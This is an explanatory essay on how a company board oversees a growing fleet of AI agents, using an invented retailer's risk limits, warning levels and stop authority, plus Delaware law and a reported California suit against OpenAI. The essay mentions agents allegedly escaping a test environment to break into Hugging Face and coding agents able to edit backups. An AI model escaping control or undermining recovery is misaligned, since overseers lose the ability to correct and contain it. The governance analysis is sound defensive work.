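Over nine months, the invented retailer triples its fleet of agents without deciding to do so at any single meeting. Customer service opens in two more countries, finance takes over the invoices of an acquired company, and engineering gives every team its own coding agent. The agents are as reliable as before and every payment stays within its cap, but the fleet as a whole now exceeds all three of the board's limits. Someone has to report this to the directors in a form that lets them decide what to do.

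### A one-page report

The directors need to see how far the company is from its limits, how uncertain that estimate is, and which figures rest on evidence. They also need to know about near misses and about changes in the number and powers of the agents, since those changes alter the risk before any loss appears. The retailer's risk department could write the following page:

> *AI agents: report to the board, third quarter*
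>
> The company is over all three limits. It has three times as many agents as in January, with the same error rates.
>
> | | Limit | Estimate | Plausible range |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Expected loss in a year | $1 million | $2.7 million | $2.1 to $4.0 million |
> | Chance of losing over $5 million | 5% | 9% | 5% to 18% |
> | Chance of losing over $20 million | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% to 2% |
>
> | Source of loss | Expected loss | Evidence |
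> |---|---|---|
> | Wrong refunds | $1.2 million | Measured from 19,200 decisions that reviewers checked |
> | Forged invoices | $0.3 million | Judged, because nobody knows how many will arrive |
> | Destructive changes to live systems | $1.2 million | Judged, because none has happened yet |
>
> These figures exclude a faulty model update that affects every agent. Engineers put the chance of one at 2% a year, which would add about $0.1 million to the expected loss.
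>
> Since August the coding agents have been able to edit the backup schedule.
>
> Near misses have risen from four to 12 a month, but the rate per action is unchanged. In the most serious, a clerk stopped a $48,000 payment to an account that an agent had changed an hour earlier.
>
> We ask the board to choose one of these options:
>
> | Choice | Expected loss | Chance of losing over $5 million | Chance of losing over $20 million | Annual cost |
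> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | Cut the fleet to its former size | $0.9 million | 2.5% | 0.3% | $8 million in lost savings |
> | Tighten the agents' limits | $0.9 million | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | $2 million for staff and software |
> | Insure losses between $5 million and $20 million | $2.3 million | 1% | 0.3% | $1.4 million premium |
> | Raise the risk appetite | $2.7 million | 9% | 1% | None beyond the losses |
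>
> The risk department recommends cutting the fleet now and restoring it once the tighter limits have passed their tests.

The company breaches the first limit regardless of the engineers' guess about destructive changes. Wrong refunds alone cost more than $1 million, and the company has measured how often they happen. If the true rate were 0.4 percent instead of 0.5, refunds and forged invoices together would still cost about $1.3 million. Whether the company breaches the other two limits depends on the guess, and at the low end of the engineers' range it roughly meets them.

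The line about backups matters because none of the figures reflect it. The retailer's loss model assumes that engineers can restore some of what an agent deletes, but an agent that can edit the backup schedule could prevent that.

### Weighing the choices

Tightening limits means having people check the riskiest refunds and payments and keeping backups that the agents cannot touch. The risk department expects the checks to halve losses from refunds and payments, and the backups should cut the average cost of a destructive change by 90%. Both figures are judgments until someone has run seeded tests and restored a backup, so the department wants to run fewer agents in the meantime.

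Insurance would reduce the rare, large losses but not the refunds, so the company would still exceed its limit on expected loss. It would also pay $1.4 million for a policy that returns about $0.5 million in an average year. The policy helps only if the insurer agrees that it covers a destructive change made by an agent with permission to make changes.

A board could reasonably raise the limit on expected loss to $3 million and leave the other two limits alone. The agents used to save $4 million a year, and if they now save $12 million, the expected loss is still about 23 percent of the savings. The two limits on large losses were based on what the company could survive, and its risk capacity is still $60 million. The board would therefore still have to reduce the chance of a large loss, probably with the protected backups.

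The directors would struggle to make that decision fairly, because they would already know the estimate when they chose the limit. They could have avoided this by requiring board approval before the original fleet grew by more than about 10 percent, the point at which its expected loss would rise from $911,000 to the $1 million limit. They would then have considered the question before the company came to rely on the extra agents.

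### Setting a warning level

Near misses vary from month to month by chance. If they happen independently at a steady average rate, the count follows a *Poisson distribution*, in which the chance of exactly *k* events when the average is *m* is

*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

For the retailer's original fleet, *m* was four. Adding up the chances shows that eight or more near misses occur in about 5 percent of normal months, and ten or more in about 0.8 percent. A higher warning level gives fewer false warnings but also misses more real problems. Suppose that the true average doubles to eight:

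| Warning level | False warning in a normal month | Catches a doubling within one month | Within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 near misses | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 10 near misses | 0.8% | 28% | 63% |

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false warning costs $20,000 in staff time and delayed payments, and a real doubling happens once every three years and costs $50,000 a month until somebody notices. The lower level costs about $10,000 a year more in false warnings, but it catches a doubling 1.7 months sooner on average. That saves $85,000 each time, or about $28,000 a year, so the retailer should use the lower level.

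The more indicators a company monitors, the more likely it is to get a false warning. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 percent chance of a false warning in a given month, the chance of at least one that month is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Staff who investigate a false warning most months will soon investigate less carefully. Setting each indicator's warning level to give a 0.8 percent chance of a false warning reduces the overall chance to 15 percent, but each indicator then misses more real problems.

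One way out is to use two levels, with a cheap response to the first and an expensive one to the second:

| Near misses in a month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | An engineer reads every case within two working days and sends the findings to the risk department |
| 10 or more | A clerk approves every payment until the risk department finds the cause |
| Any that only luck stopped | The chief risk officer hears the same day, whatever the count |

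The company should decide on these actions before it needs them. When a warning arrives, the evidence is still ambiguous, and because so many warnings are false, the head of finance can always argue plausibly that this one is too. Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning emails before the market opened but had no instructions for responding to them. An action chosen in advance will sometimes be wrong, so someone independent should be able to cancel it by giving a written reason.

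The Poisson calculation needs correcting in practice because near misses often come in clusters. One bad model update or one persistent criminal can cause several. If clustering doubles the variance, eight or more near misses occur in about 11 percent of normal months, rather than 5 percent.

The warning level also has to change with the size of the fleet. A fleet three times as large would have 12 near misses in a normal month, so the old level of eight would trigger a warning in 91 percent of months. A level of 19 would give a false warning in about 4 percent of months and detect a doubling in near misses within a month 87 percent of the time, because larger counts vary less in proportion to their size. The board needs both the total and the rate, because the company bears the losses from every agent.

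### Who can stop an agent

A board that meets every two months cannot supervise a payment agent. An agent that never exceeded its cap of $1 million in any 24 hours could still send about $60 million between two meetings, which is the retailer's whole risk capacity. The directors therefore have to decide in advance who acts for them:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Calculate the company's position and report it | The risk department, directly to the board's risk committee |
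| Check those figures | Internal audit |
| Stop an agent | Any engineer or clerk on duty, without asking anyone |
| Restart it | The agent's owner and the chief risk officer together |
| Raise a limit temporarily, within the appetite | The chief risk officer, for at most 14 days |
| Raise the appetite | The board |

The company deliberately makes it easier to stop the agent than to restart it. A mistaken stop means a few hours of late payments, provided the company can make payments without the agent, whereas hesitating during a real theft can cost $1 million. This works only if nobody gets into trouble for a mistaken stop. The head of finance should not be able to overrule a stop alone, because the finance department's savings depend on the agent. The risk department's bonuses should not depend on those savings either.

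A temporary increase in a limit needs an end date that the software enforces, since US examiners have found brokers without adequate procedures for ending such increases. The risk committee's chair should also hear about serious events between meetings. Under its reporting rules, Boeing aimed to inform the board or its safety committee of a significant safety incident within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable.

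KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) suggests that directors ask whether somebody is accountable for supervising each system and whether management has tested the shutdown mechanism. KPMG sells advice on this subject, but the answers to both questions are easy to check. The retailer can answer the second with the date and result of its last shutdown drill.

### How a breach becomes normal

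If the board does nothing about a breach this quarter and no large loss follows, the breach will look less alarming next quarter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analyzed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. As more flights came back with damaged seals, engineers accepted a wider range of damage, and each safe return became a reason to launch again. The night before the last launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned against flying in the cold, but they could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers overruled them.

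Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures. They had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, so a rule against recklessness would not have stopped them.

A few years without a large loss are poor evidence that the retailer is within its limit. With a 9 percent chance each year of losing more than $5 million, it has a 62 percent chance of going five years without such a loss. If it were exactly at its 5 percent limit, the chance would be 77 percent, which is not much higher.

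To keep breaches from becoming routine, the board can give every exception an end date and require each report to include the number of months the company has been over its limit. A second extension should need a vote of the full board. If the directors raise a limit, they should record in the minutes what has changed in the business since they set it, and "nothing has gone wrong" should not count as a change. Publishing the limit may help a little, although Anthropic dropped its published commitment to pause unilaterally.

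### What surveys show about boards

Incidents involving AI already reach senior managers often, according to a survey by IBM, which sells software for governing AI and so has a commercial interest in the finding. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that IBM surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East, and eight in ten said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organizations, 40 percent cited a change in AI policy as a response.

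The other 60 percent did not necessarily ignore a problem. The question covered everything from data exposure to a bad decision by an AI system, and some incidents need a repair rather than a new policy. The question also counted incidents that reached only the executives, so the share that directors heard about must be the same or lower.

Fifty-six percent of respondents said that when deployment outpaces governance, they press ahead within agreed risk limits. Only 37 percent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. So at least 19 percent press ahead within limits but have no such estimate. Their limits may be sensible restrictions on access or permissions, but their boards cannot compare the resulting financial risk with what the company can afford to lose.

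The survey also found that 98 percent of respondents had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about who was accountable when an agent causes harm. Only 17 percent gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

Veeam, which sells data backup and protection, published a second survey, for which the polling company Censuswide questioned 1,000 IT, data and security decision-makers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. According to ITWeb's *AI governance fuels boardroom tension* (2026), 67 percent said employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that the IT department could not fully track, and 39 percent reported more scrutiny from the board. A board can scrutinize only the agents it hears about, so some of these workflows may escape that scrutiny.

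### Directors' duties in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts decide when shareholders can hold directors personally liable for poor oversight. Lawsuits of this kind are called *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they never set up a system for reporting risks, or if they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough.

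A board that receives no reports is the most exposed to legal claims. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell, Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim against the directors proceed. JD Supra notes that the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety and no schedule for discussing it. The company's nominal compliance with federal food-safety rules did not show that the board was monitoring food safety.

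Boeing's directors, by contrast, had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the board's safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Management had even reported a form of seeded test, in which staff hid debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors would find it. Shareholders sued after a door plug blew off one of the company's aircraft at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August.

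The shareholders used 95 pages of their complaint to describe what the board had received, and argued that nearly every update was a red flag. Zurn answered that this argument would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must concern the kind of misconduct that caused the harm.

The ruling usefully protects boards that ask for bad news, but it also shows how little the law demands. Directors who want to control a risk have to ask for more than the law requires. Boeing's employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, and the board's papers described the problem as steady from 2021 to 2023. Because management was working on it, Zurn treated it as a risk under management rather than a red flag. A safety engineer reading the same papers might have asked why three years of effort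 had brought no meaningful improvement.

Zurn also distinguished business risk, where directors have wide discretion, from legal compliance, where they have no discretion to knowingly break the law. Most of the retailer's limits concern business risk, so a Delaware court would probably not treat a decision to tolerate $2.7 million in expected losses as bad faith. But if the directors learned that the agents were systematically refusing refunds the law requires, they could not let the practice continue just because its cost fell within the risk appetite.

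Nobody yet knows how the courts will apply this to agents. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. Shareholders have begun to bring related cases elsewhere. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit in a California federal court alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings about unlawful AI training. Other judges may also be less strict with shareholders than Zurn was. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* contrasts the ruling with other recent cases that took a broader view.

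Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for critical risks, keep escalation processes working, and record at the time how they responded to what was reported to them. The retailer's one-page report does part of this, but the minutes also need to record which choice the directors made and why.

### California's suit against OpenAI

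A state can also sue the company. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. The suit is against OpenAI's corporate entities under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the state does not have to show that directors acted in bad faith. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

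The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A board should want to receive the number of such incidents, along with the number of tests, before a prosecutor does. The state's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control.

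Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. It said that since the attack it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior.

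If the allegation about internal policies succeeds, a written limit that staff ignore could be worse for a company in court than no limit. The company would do better to write only limits it can enforce, and to record each breach and how it responded, than to make its limits vaguer.

### Do board reports create false confidence?

Jørgensen (2026) observes in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors are part-time and depend heavily on what management shows them. This gives critics of board dashboards a strong argument, because managers choose the indicators, and a manager whose project is at stake will prefer the ones that stay green. A figure such as "9 percent" looks equally reliable whether it comes from 19,200 checked refunds or from one engineer's guess. Before 2008, banks' boards had plenty of precise figures, and the precision was part of the problem.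 Boeing's directors also had long reports, but these did not prevent four bolts from being left out of one of the company's aircraft.

AI can make this worse if it also does the monitoring. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera points out that a monitoring system determines which risks become visible. He argues that a falling number of alerts can be as worrying as a sudden rise, and that directors should notice when their monitor's results diverge from outside signals such as whistleblower complaints or regulatory inquiries.

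Directors don't see the company more clearly without a dashboard, because they then hear only anecdotes, usually from the managers who run the agents. No anecdote would have revealed that the larger fleet had roughly tripled the chance of losing more than $20 million, from 0.3 to 1 percent. Directors also have no number to compare with their limit, so whether it has been breached becomes a matter of opinion.

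That reply is right about numbers in general, but it doesn't justify relying on a report that only the people who wrote it can check. The retailer's page is better than most because it gives ranges, separates measured figures from those based on judgment, and names a risk it leaves out. The directors can go further by picking one figure each quarter and having internal audit trace it back to the logs. They can also have an auditor test the reporting line. With the agreement of the risk committee's chair, and without telling anyone else, the auditor plants a harmless breach of a payment limit in the test data that feeds the report and times how long the news takes to reach the chair. If it takes nine days, or never arrives, the directors should reconsider every earlier report that showed no breaches.
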